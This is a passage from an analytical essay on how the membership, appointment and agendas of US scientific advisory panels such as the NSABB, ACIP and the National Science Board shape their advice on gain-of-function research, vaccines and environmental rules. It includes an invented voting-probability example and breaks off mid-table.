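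Professional risk assessors make errors too. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who was neither a virologist nor a professional risk assessor, found that Gryphon had put the reproduction number of SARS (the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak) at 1.5, when the best estimates were about 3. Gryphon had also put the death rate in the 1918 flu at 10% to 20% of those infected, when its source mostly gave 0.5% to 3% of those who fell ill.

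### A worked example

The panel in this example is invented, and its numbers come from no study. It has 15 members, who vote independently and decide by majority. If a proposal is too dangerous to allow, each field member approves it with probability 0.55 and each outsider with probability 0.35. If a proposal is safe enough, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.60. When every member has the same probability *p* of voting yes, the chance that the panel approves is the chance of at least eight yes votes:

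$$P(\text{approve}) = \sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

| Panel | Approves a too-dangerous proposal | Approves a safe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 field members | 65% | over 99% |
| 8 field members and 7 outsiders | 36% | 98% |
| 15 outsiders | 11% | 79% |

Field members and outsiders differ by 20 percentage points in how often they approve dangerous proposals as individuals, and by 54 points when they vote in panels. The gap widens because majority voting amplifies whatever most members are inclined to do, a result that the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. Adding more members who share the field's lean makes approval of a dangerous proposal more likely, and a panel of 101 field members would approve one about 84% of the time. A panel of 101 outsiders would almost never approve a dangerous proposal and would pass 98% of the safe ones, because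 each outsider in this example is right more often than not about both dangerous and safe proposals.

Real members do not vote independently, because they hear the same presentations and defer to the same respected colleagues. If all 15 followed one member, the approval rates for a dangerous proposal would return to 55% and 35%. Most real panels probably lie between full independence and following one member, so the gap in approval rates is smaller than the table suggests.

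Which panel is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one proposal in ten is too dangerous, the all-field panel does less harm than the all-outsider panel as long as approving a dangerous proposal is less than about 3.5 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. If only one in a hundred is too dangerous, the threshold rises to about 39. A critic worried about a pandemic will put the ratio far above either threshold, but a virologist who worries about delayed vaccines and doubts that the experiments could start a pandemic may not. So two people who agree on every number in the table could still want different panels.

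### From permissive to biased

The example assumes that the panel leans towards permissive rules. With a real panel, an observer has to infer the lean, and a record of approvals is poor evidence of it. Smith and Kamradt-Scott reported that NIH funded more than 50,000 projects a year, of which fewer than 800 involved microbes and toxins covered by the government's misuse policy. NIH classified ten of the projects it funded at outside institutions as being of concern. The two took these numbers as a sign that oversight need not be a burden, but a critic could take them as a sign of leniency. Either reading is possible because careful and lenient reviewers would both pass most projects if most were harmless.

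In medical ethics, Dennis Thompson's much-cited definition describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a substantial risk of undue influence (quoted in *Hospital physician payment mechanisms in Austria*). Under that definition, a virologist on a virology panel has a conflict even if all of their votes are sound.

Outsiders can sometimes check the reasons for a permissive finding. Denison and Ralph Baric, another coronavirus researcher, wrote to the board in November 2014 to oppose the pause on coronavirus work. They pointed out that the MERS virus, then killing about 40% of known patients, could not infect mice, so testing drugs in mice meant altering either the virus or the mice. They also described an experimental SARS vaccine that had looked effective in ordinary mouse tests. In tests with a mouse-adapted virus that caused severe disease, it failed to protect older animals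 and provoked a harmful immune reaction. Both men had laboratories that the pause could affect, but other scientists could repeat the experiments. They also complained that no recognised coronavirus specialist had taken part in the board's October meeting. In December, NIH allowed five MERS and flu projects to resume.

Gryphon Scientific's *Additional Interview Data* (2016) reports interviews with 86 people. By Lipsitch's count, more than 80% of the input to the firm's benefit assessment came from scientists who studied potential pandemic pathogens or agencies that funded them, and about 12% of the people interviewed had expressed reservations. Gryphon Scientific explained in *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Studies* that it had interviewed only researchers about some laboratory details, such as how many ferrets an experiment uses, because nobody else knew them. That is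 a fair reason to rely on researchers for details of risk, but not for benefits, which vaccine makers and health officials can judge. Yet the assessment found that nearly all the benefits could be obtained in other ways, a finding that Lipsitch noted and could use against the research.

Boards with many field members have also backed stricter rules. In 2016 the NSABB proposed extra review before funding, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In January 2023 it endorsed wider oversight the day after Goodrum and the other virologists published their statement, WFDD (2023) reported. But Michael Osterholm, then a member, complained in 2012 about how the board had reached its decision on the bird-flu papers.

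If one in ten of the proposals in the invented example is too dangerous, approval by the all-field panel lowers the chance that a proposal is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%, while approval by the outsiders lowers it to under 2%. Refusal by the field panel raises the chance to 98%, against 32% for refusal by the outsiders. This suggests that if field members do lean the way critics say, officials can learn little from their approvals but should take their calls for restriction very seriously.

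### Outsiders' stakes

Defenders reply that nobody on a panel is neutral. *Beyond Money* (2020), an article on conflicts of interest in medicine, counts status, recognition and moral conviction as interests that can sway a professional, and suggests that moral interests may be more potent than money. Critics of risky research have all of these interests. Salzberg told the board that one of his magazine articles against it had drawn more than 50,000 views. Nickels, who regarded the Senate bill as a de facto ban on gain-of-function research, suggested people to Undark for the board the bill would create. Smith and Kamradt-Scott recommended a panel drawn from many disciplines and added that they would include political science, "given our profession".

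People who call for stricter review may also have a financial interest. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) called for wider and more independent review. Its six authors, who include Relman and Lipsitch, disclosed that they had all received support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for work on preventing pandemics. If people worry more about laboratory accidents, funding will probably go to more people who study them.

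This reply weakens any claim that outsiders are impartial, but it does not show that all panels are equally biased. When members lean the same way, their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Virologists share an interest in the freedom to do virology. Outsiders drawn from public health, ethics, vaccine companies and towns near laboratories have interests too, but there is less reason to expect them to agree. A panel made up entirely of biosecurity specialists would also share a bias, and might block useful work as predictably as a panel of virologists lets dangerous work through.

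Pannu and colleagues proposed a different kind of panel, in which experts in natural science, engineering, safety, security, public health, vaccine development and ethics would review the riskiest experiments. Anyone whose agency might fund or take part in the work would stay out of the decision, but virologists could still serve on the panel. Goodrum and colleagues would say that much of this already exists, since people with varied expertise assess proposals at several stages before an experiment begins.

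## The case that appointment and agenda matter more than membership

Defenders and critics of panels like the NSABB argue about the members, but on a third view the officials around the panel matter more. Officials choose the members, write the question, supply the staff, decide when the panel meets and can often dismiss it. Any large profession contains people who disagree, so an official who wants a particular answer can usually find qualified people who already agree with it.

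In the invented panel of 15 virologists, each member approves a too-dangerous proposal with probability 0.55. That figure could be an average across a profession in which half are lenient and approve with probability 0.75, and half are strict and approve with probability 0.35. If an official picks 15 virologists at random, the panel approves the proposal 65% of the time, as before. If the official picks only lenient virologists, it approves 98% of the time. If the official picks only strict ones, it approves 11% of the time, the same as the panel of outsiders. The choice of virologists can therefore change the approval rate by 87 percentage points, compared with 54 for replacing randomly chosen virologists with outsiders. The official has to know who is strict, but this is often easy because virologists on both sides of the gain-of-function dispute have signed public statements.

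In April 2025, U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five outside researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change and asked them to review the science. Several were climate scientists, so their occupations alone would have suggested that the panel reflected its field. They worked in private, outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and their report disputed the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026), a *Nature* analysis reprinted in Scientific American, reports that the department's own reviewers had called parts of the report misleading before publication. In January 2026, a court ruled for two advocacy groups that had sued over the way Wright set up the panel.

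### How the EPA used its experts

The best-known scholarly source for this view is Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise US regulators. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a later summary of her work, Jasanoff wrote that nobody can fix the boundary between science and policy in advance, because advisers and officials draw it during the advisory process. If she is right, whoever controls that process also helps decide which questions count as scientific.

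Jasanoff's main case is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Laws of the 1970s required the agency to act against chemicals before there was proof that they harmed people. It therefore had to estimate human cancer risk from animal tests, which required an assumption at each step. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, counted seven formal principles for identifying carcinogens in 1972 and 17 by 1975. The White House science office listed 31 in 1985. Each new principle gave opponents something else to dispute, and EPA increasingly looked for outside scientists to endorse its reasoning.

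The agency also chose which scientists to ask. In 1977 a subcommittee of its Science Advisory Board was hostile to a proposed ozone standard, so EPA took the standard to a separate panel led by Carl Shy, who was known to favor stricter limits. In 1981, under a new president, EPA wanted to leave formaldehyde largely unregulated and cited a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and agency staff. In 1983 a House investigation disclosed a list of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment to appoint. The agency's preference had moved from strict to loose regulation and its choice of experts had changed with it, though the scientific professions can hardly have changed that much in four years.

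Once EPA had repaired relations with its board, the board's approval became valuable. In 1986 the White House budget office held up EPA's new cancer guidelines and proposed to rewrite four of them, because its officials thought the agency's assumptions overstated the risks. EPA got its own version through with help from a powerful congressman and the board, which had reviewed and approved the guidelines. A few years later William Reilly, the head of EPA, asked the board to check a ranking of 31 environmental problems by the agency's staff. The board assembled 45 experts, not all of them scientists. One subcommittee sorted problems into high, medium and low risk, while another would only name areas where the risk might be relatively high. The experts wrote that subjective values would always influence such rankings. Their report was still widely seen as a scientific reassessment, which Jasanoff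 attributed largely to the independent body behind it.

The same history shows a limit to the argument, because a standing panel can resist current officials who did not choose its members. In 1977 EPA could not get the answer it wanted from its own advisory board, so it had to go elsewhere in public view and damaged its reputation. Jasanoff's cases are also mostly controversies, so they show that officials sometimes steer advice, but not how often they do so on the hundreds of panels that attract no attention.

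### NIH as funder and host

NIH funds pathogen research, which gives it a conflict of interest, and it holds several of these powers over the NSABB, including approving its agenda and hiring its risk consultants. Critics have complained about how NIH has used some of them, including over the agenda of the board's March 2012 meeting on bird flu.

NIH can also leave a panel idle. Wolinetz told *Nature* that NIH's leaders had historically consulted the Advisory Committee to the Director and the Scientific Management Review Board about large reorganizations and shifts in funding. In 2025 NIH cut thousands of projects on subjects the administration disfavored and centralized its review of grants. It convened neither body, though both still officially existed, so neither could give unwelcome advice, whoever its members were.

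The funder's conflict gives NIH's leaders influence over the advice, and the direction of that influence depends on who leads the agency and what the president wants. NIH suspended funding for gain-of-function work in 2014 and again in 2025, when the White House wanted it to. Critics usually expect the conflict to produce permissive findings, and in 2015 they could suspect that an NIH-run panel would protect virology. By 2026 they could as easily have suspected that such a panel would be used to justify a ban.

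Outsiders know even less about the HHS reviewers who examine individual proposals for the riskiest experiments, such as Kawaoka's. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS publish more about this process, including the reviewers' composition and expertise and how they apply the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO found that HHS had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025, though HHS and other departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 biosafety and biosecurity recommendations GAO had made over a decade.

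HHS may have had a reason to say little about the reviewers, since scientists on both sides of this dispute have received abuse. But the department could describe the reviewers' fields and employers without naming anyone. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many reviewers work in the field, or how many work for the agency that would fund the experiment. Some HHS officials told the auditors that they supported sharing general information about risk reviews with the public.

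### The EPA's ban on its own grantees, 2017

Agencies can also use conflict-of-interest rules to change who sits on a panel. On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of EPA, issued a directive barring anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving on an EPA advisory committee. Pruitt said members of three committees had received about $77 million in agency grants over three years, and argued that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. He exempted people whose grants went to state, tribal or local governments.

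Pruitt's concern was reasonable. An adviser whose laboratory depends on EPA money may hesitate to criticize EPA, and critics of NIH make the same argument about virologists. But the directive did not ban people who worked for companies that EPA regulates. EPA pays for much of the academic research on pollution, so the rule mainly affected university scientists. A university toxicologist with an EPA grant had to give up the grant or the seat, while a chemical company's toxicologist could serve without leaving the company.

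Two courts ruled against the directive in 2020. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal judge in New York found that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the change. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, a federal appeals court in Washington found the directive arbitrary because EPA had not explained why it was departing from its earlier position and from government-wide ethics rules, which let grantees serve. EPA did not appeal the New York decision, and the ban ended.

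Neither court had to decide whether grants bias advisers, so a court might uphold a better-explained ban. To show that the conflict rule was a pretext, a challenger would also need evidence of what Pruitt intended. The rule was one-sided in a way that suggests pretext, because it left out the financial interest that most obviously conflicts with regulating pollution.

### The vaccine advisers, 2025

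On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. Explaining the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* article that HHS republished, he wrote that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had never recommended against a vaccine, even ones that manufacturers later withdrew.

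Kennedy's evidence was mostly old. He cited a House investigation from 2000, which found that the CDC had given every member a waiver from its conflict rules. In 1997, four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. Those ties were a failure of the rules, but they do not clearly explain a vote in favor. A member with a financial interest in a rival vaccine might want to slow Rotashield down, or might welcome a first recommendation because it could make it easier for the rival to be recommended later.

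He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions on 97% of members' disclosure forms. At his confirmation hearing he had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. An incomplete form is not itself a conflict, although it can hide one.

Two months after the dismissals, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie published *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025), which used HHS's own disclosure database to study 99 ACIP voting meetings between 2000 and 2024. The share of voting members at each meeting who reported a financial tie to the maker of the vaccine under discussion or to a competitor, averaged by year, fell from 42.8% to 5.0%.

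| Share of voting members at ACIP meetings | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Recused themselves | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

About 14 members voted at an average meeting in the last period, so 6.2% is less than one person per meeting. Most of the remaining ties were research grants, which go to people who run vaccine trials.

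The data rely on members' own reports of their ties, and the inspector general had found such reports incomplete. The recusal rate was only a third of the rate of reported conflicts, which could mean that some members voted when they should not have. Kanter and colleagues offered a more innocent explanation, that members may also have listed past ties or ties that the CDC did not count as conflicts. Lurie, a coauthor, heads a health advocacy group and had publicly criticized the dismissals, though anyone can check the counts against the database.

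Similarly, only one of the 17 people whom Kennedy removed had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health, and she had recused herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research. She appears to be Yvonne Maldonado, a Stanford professor who had worked on Pfizer's trials. BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP's Conflicts of Interest Are 'a Red Herring'* (2025) reported that in June 2024 Maldonado stood aside from a vote on COVID-19 vaccines and abstained from one on vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. Kennedy wrote that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies, but CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* (2025) noted that his statement did not detail any conflicts among the members at the time.

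Kennedy made a stronger argument than the financial one when he wrote that most members probably meant to serve the public, but that "immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms" had made them uncritical. Critics make a similar argument about virologists on the NSABB. Low rates of reported conflicts cannot refute it, because disclosure forms don't record professional stakes. But the fact that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine doesn't show that it was biased. By the time ACIP considers a product, the Food and Drug Administration has normally judged it safe and effective, so even a strict committee would endorse most of what it saw.

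The same test of professional stakes should apply to the new members. Kennedy named eight of them two days later. Two, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Joe Ross, a professor at the Yale School of Medicine, told BioSpace that many of the new members had "intellectual conflicts of interest" because of their established views on vaccines. Kennedy had promised only that they would not work directly for the vaccine industry, and paid testimony against a manufacturer does not break that promise. But that income also depends on a view about vaccines, so a rule meant to protect independent judgment would cover it as well as pay from the industry.

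HHS (2025) also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest. It said that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028 without removing members. Jasanoff's work offers officials some support. If advice on vaccines mixes science with judgments about acceptable risk, an elected government has a fair claim to influence who makes those judgments. But members serve overlapping terms so that no single administration can replace a whole panel at once. The conflict rule looks like a pretext mainly because it would have removed one member at most, while the wish for a majority explains removing all of them.

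The new committee soon recommended flu vaccines without thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and began reviewing the national immunization schedule, according to *JAMA Study Finds Vaccine Panel Conflicts Minimal Before Kennedy's Overhaul* (2025), from the news digest Particle. A CDC page at the time described thimerosal as having a record of being very safe. In December 2025 the committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus.

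This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, because the secretary replaced every member of the panel while its formal task stayed the same. The new members differed from the old ones more in their opinions than in their occupations. Kulldorff is a biostatistician who has studied vaccine safety, and Malone is a physician who did early laboratory work on mRNA. But the agenda also changed. The draft for the first meeting included thimerosal and a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, although no new product of that kind had recently won approval. So the effect of the new members can't be separated from that of the new questions. The secretary controlled both, which fits the third view.

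The committee's loss of knowledge is harder to measure. Jason Schwartz, who studies vaccine policy at Yale, told BioSpace that membership had been reserved for national leaders in the field. So few companies make vaccines, he said, that leading researchers were likely to have worked with some of them. A rule against any past tie would exclude many of the people who know how a trial can go wrong. When Maldonado recused herself, the committee could still use her knowledge when it considered other vaccines, but it lost that knowledge when she was dismissed.

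In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointments after the American Academy of Pediatrics sued. The judge ruled that the appointments probably violated the legal requirement that panels be fairly balanced, Scientific American reported. HHS then revised the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus on the risks of vaccines. The charter determines what the committee discusses, even if a court requires its membership to be balanced.

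### The National Science Board, 2026

On 24 April 2026, all 22 members of the National Science Board received emails that ended their appointments immediately and gave no reason. The board oversees the National Science Foundation, a leading funder of basic research in the United States, and advises the president and Congress. Its members came from universities and industry and served staggered six-year terms.

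A few days later the White House gave a reason for the National Science Board firing. A spokesperson said that *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, raised constitutional questions about the board because its members hold powers from Congress without Senate confirmation. Taylor (2026) explains in *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* that patent judges in that case, whom the Senate had not confirmed, were making decisions that no confirmed official could review. The Court ordered that the director of the patent office be able to review them.

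The legal question has some basis, because the board does more than advise: the law gives it a role in approving large awards and the foundation's budget. Its members needed Senate confirmation until Congress dropped the requirement in 2011. But in *Arthrex* the Court kept the judges and added a reviewer, and the NSF director, who is Senate-confirmed, could presumably review the board's decisions. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said that the board knew of the ruling and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations.

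House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to President Trump on NSB Firings* (2026) pointed out that if unconfirmed members cannot lawfully hold these powers, new unconfirmed members cannot either, so the White House could not refill the board until Congress changed the law. The White House said it wanted to work with Congress to update the statute, which is consistent with its explanation. As of 17 May it had not announced when it would appoint replacements, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). Appointing a new board under the old law would be strong evidence that the constitutional reason was a pretext.

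Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, gave a simpler defense, saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the administration's priorities. That fairly describes a political appointee's job, but it fits less well with a board whose members serve six-year terms, longer than a president's, and must by law be eminent in their fields.

Nobody accused the members of conflicts of interest, and about a third of them were Trump's own appointees. Their removal is therefore weak evidence about conflict rules, but it shows that an expert's occupation, and even the party of the president who appointed them, may not protect them from dismissal. The immediate effect was the loss of a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China, which members expected to release around their meeting on 5 May. Some speculated that the White House wanted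 to stop them from lobbying for NSF's budget or to make room for advisers to a new director.

NSF's science advisory board had lost influence before its members were fired. Victor McCrary, its chair, told *Nature* that NSF's leaders had been instructed not to share spending plans with the board, although its duties included approving the budget. Other members said the instruction came from the White House budget office. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, a chemical engineer on the board, agreed with scientists who had criticized it for not protesting more forcefully, and said "we should have been speaking up all along", as Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* (2026) reported.

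### Closing panels altogether

Most of the panels terminated in 2025 received less publicity. *Nature* counted more than 100 across the government. By its count, HHS ended 77, up from two in fiscal year 2024; Public Citizen counted 75. NASA ended six of 11, and NSF ended 14 of 52. HHS committees held 91 meetings open to the public, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade.

Officials said many of the panels were redundant. White House spokesperson Kush Desai argued that a glut of taxpayer-funded committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wolinetz, a critic of the closures, accepted that some panels outlive their purpose and that agencies should regularly ask whether each is worth its cost. Nicola Fox, who runs NASA's science programs, said the agency still gets advice from the National Academies and elsewhere. The Energy Department merged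 six specialist panels into one, and Persis Drell, the physicist who chairs it, said she wanted to reassure scientists that it was listening.

Pruning is a less convincing explanation for closing the long COVID committee, which HHS set up in 2023, than it would be for closing a few dormant panels. The committee gave patients a voice equal to that of researchers and doctors, according to Ian Simon, who used to run the department's office on the disease. Closing it removed outsiders along with specialists. Juan Meza, a mathematician who had sat on one of the merged Energy Department panels, asked how good the advice could be from people with "only passing knowledge" of some areas.

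Some dismissed advisers have continued their work without the government. After the Commerce Department closed a committee on census methods in March 2025, its members formed an independent version and published recommendations. Other scientists have set up unofficial rivals to the vaccine and autism panels. These groups choose their own members and questions, so no official can steer them or shut them down. But agencies have no duty to respond to them, and the scientists who run them decide who is qualified to join.

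## What the US pathogen research panels recommended

Between 2011 and 2023 the NSABB gave the government four major sets of advice on research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. This record is a natural place to check whether panel members from the field favor permissive findings. That requires knowing, for each decision, who sat on the panel, what most of the field wanted, and what the panel recommended. What the field wanted is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is mostly letters, society statements and public comments, and people with strong views write more of these.

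### Withholding the details, December 2011

In autumn 2011, *Science* was considering Ron Fouchier's paper on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals, and *Nature* was considering Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. NIH had funded both projects. The government asked the NSABB how the journals should handle the papers, since someone could use the methods to make such a virus.

The members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let people repeat the experiments. HHS accepted this advice and passed it on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it, according to the official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

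In January 2012, 22 members explained their reasoning in *Science*. They called their advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" and wrote that full publication would do more harm than good. They argued that governments could prepare for a pandemic knowing only that such a virus was possible. They also compared the moment to Asilomar and discussed asking scientists to hold back similar results until there was agreement on how to handle them.

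Sixteen of the 22 members worked at universities or medical schools. The other six came from two companies, two foundations and two contract research organizations. A clear majority were life scientists, but people who did this kind of experiment were not a majority. At least four members (Kenneth Berns, Lynn Enquist, Michael Imperiale and Stanley Lemon) were virologists, though none of those four specialized in flu.

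Flu researchers mostly wanted the papers published. They accepted a delay, and on 20 January Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced a 60-day pause in some of their H5N1 work. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 people in Geneva, including people directly involved in the research or its oversight and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The group still preferred full disclosure. They thought knowledgeable scientists could easily work out any omitted details, and that nobody could quickly build a system for sharing those details only with people who needed them.

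The Geneva meeting is the closest thing in this record to a second panel answering the same question. It included more people with a direct part in the work than the NSABB did, and it reached the more permissive answer, as critics would predict. But its members had also heard new data and explanations from the authors, and some came from countries that stood to gain from the information. WHO had also told everyone to look for practical solutions and leave the wider debate for later. Any of these differences could explain the result.

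The December advice does not fit the claim that the board leaned permissive. The board advised restricting publication, although the researchers opposed any restrictions. The *Science* article credits Robert Webster, a leading flu virologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, with a substantial contribution to the board's work.

### The reversal, March 2012

After the Geneva meeting, the authors revised their papers, and HHS called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The 18 voting members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

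The board supported unrestricted publication unless the information could be directly misused to cause significant harm in the near term, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The members therefore disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's paper would give real help to someone who wanted to cause harm soon.

The majority thought the paper would not immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also thought the findings could help health officials track bird flu, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The six dissenters thought the paper would immediately help such a person. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance systems could not spot a dangerous new strain before it spread, and looking for the mutations found in the laboratory might distract officials from more important ones in nature.

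This permissive finding matched what the researchers wanted. But the same board had unanimously advised the opposite three months earlier, so something other than the members' occupations must explain the change.

The papers, the supporting evidence and the rules had all changed. On 29 March, the day the board met, the government issued its first policy for overseeing research of this kind. The majority cited the policy as a sign that future work would get attention before anyone had a manuscript ready.

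The choices had also changed. The *Nature* journalist Brendan Maher reported that officials had essentially ruled out publishing a shortened version because they thought sharing the full data only with vetted experts would be too difficult, so members had to vote for full publication or none (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The board still said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

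Removing an option can reverse a panel's recommendation even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose all 18 members liked the shortened version best, but 12 preferred full publication to no publication and six preferred the opposite. They would vote unanimously for the shortened version in December and split 12 to 6 for full publication in March. These preferences can't fully explain the votes, because the six dissenters also voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They must have judged that paper less dangerous than Fouchier's, or less dangerous than it had looked in December.

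Members also heard from Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had paid for the research. Imperiale told Undark that both argued for publishing the papers. NIH also ran the meeting, so the funder had a conflict of interest. Imperiale found the public health argument compelling and voted to publish, but he remembered sitting in the airport afterward, exhausted, wondering what would happen if he was wrong.

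### Osterholm's letter and Patterson's reply

Two weeks after the vote, Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. Someone leaked the letter to the press. CIDRAP News reported his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and Patterson's answers, dated 25 April, in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News.

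| Osterholm's charge | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| NIH chose an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". | NIH wanted only a rigorous discussion. It sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him. |
| NIH asked the board to reconsider its earlier advice. | The board's task was to judge the revised papers, not the originals. |
| The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. | The board's own members were experts chosen to give impartial advice, and most of them judged that the papers would not directly enable misuse. |
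| Nobody from frontline bird-flu surveillance spoke. | An Agriculture Department official and a WHO assistant director-general represented that work. |
| Senior flu experts whom he had tried to have invited were missing. | NIH had received no suggestions from him. |
| The classified security briefing was one of the most "useless" he had attended. | Several agencies gave the briefing, and many members called it "thorough and helpful". |
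| The board had "kicked the can down the road" on the larger policy questions. | He was confusing a narrow task with a wider debate that the government was already pursuing. |

Osterholm thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, though he wrote that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He also told Maher that he supported this kind of research, which makes him hard to dismiss as an opponent of the field. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

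Patterson's best reply is that a member who thought the speakers were one-sided had about a week to object to the draft agenda and apparently did not. She also gave specific names or roles where Osterholm had said that a kind of expert was absent. Their accounts conflict on whether he had suggested other experts, and neither news report includes the emails that would settle it.

Patterson's answer about disinterested experts is weaker. Osterholm was asking for technical advice from people who knew the methods but had nothing to gain from the decision. Patterson pointed to the board, but most members did not work on flu genetics and had to rely on whoever briefed them. Neither news account reports her denying that the briefers did similar research. Any plan that keeps specialists off a panel and calls them as witnesses instead has the same problem, because whoever picks the witnesses can bias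 the result.

The letters show that NIH controlled the agenda and that people with a professional stake supplied important evidence, but they don't show that different speakers would have changed the four votes needed to turn the 12-to-6 majority into a minority.

### Eleven members leave, July 2014

The board's charter called for two meetings a year, but the board did not meet for almost two years after November 2012, a gap that Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) criticized. On 13 July 2014, NIH emailed 11 of the 23 voting members to say that it had found their replacements. These 11 were the last of the board's original members. The email came during a series of accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and smallpox.

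NIH called the change routine rotation and said it had already extended these members' terms several times. David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that the change related to positions members had taken, but no evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who was also leaving, told CIDRAP News, "They did not target us for our views" (*Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*). He was more critical of NIH for having "mothballed" the board and so losing many experienced people at once.

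Richard Ebright, a Rutgers microbiologist outside the board, was harsher. He told Reuters there was "no serious doubt" that NIH meant to eliminate review of the riskiest research, the Lincoln Daily News reported. HHS denied that NIH had marginalized its advisers, according to The Peninsula's version of the Reuters story.

Begley and Morgan, also for Reuters, reported a dismissed member's surprise that the list of dismissed members covered virtually everyone with experience of the H5N1 debate. That was an exaggeration. Of the 22 people who had signed the January 2012 article, 15 were still on the board in July 2014. Ten of them left and five stayed (Berns, Patrick Fitch, Christine Grant, Joseph Kanabrocki and Jeffery Miller).

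The 11 removed members also held different views. Osterholm had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Imperiale had voted for it. Relman and Arturo Casadevall later became prominent on different sides of the argument over the funding pause. An official who wanted a more lenient board would have had reason to remove only some of them, whereas length of service explains all 11 removals.

The board also continued to work on this subject after the replacements. NIH's email had said that the next meeting would deal with educational materials for a new policy. Then in October the White House announced the funding pause and gave the board the job of advising on the whole question. That is hard to reconcile with Ebright's reading, unless the laboratory accidents forced officials to change their plans. The accidents probably did force a change in the agenda, but there is no public evidence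 about why NIH chose July for the emails.

### Two symposia, 2014 and 2016

The government also asked the National Academies to hold two public symposia. The planners of the first, in December 2014, had to bring together people with different views on how to assess the risks and benefits. The second was held in March 2016 to collect reactions to the NSABB's draft advice. NIH, which had requested the work, shared the cost of the first symposium with three foundations and the Academies.

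A symposium of this kind does not produce recommendations. A planning committee chooses the topics and speakers, and rapporteurs then summarize what people said. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired both planning committees, told the 2014 audience that he would not try to reach consensus. The summary, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), "offers no consensus conclusions or recommendations". An ordinary Academies study committee, by contrast, debates the evidence and signs its conclusions.

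Even so, planners have some influence, because they decide who speaks and on what. The published biographies in the 2014 summary and in the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) make it possible to count them by occupation:

| Occupation of planning committee members | December 2014 | March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on viruses or vaccines against them | 5 | 2 |
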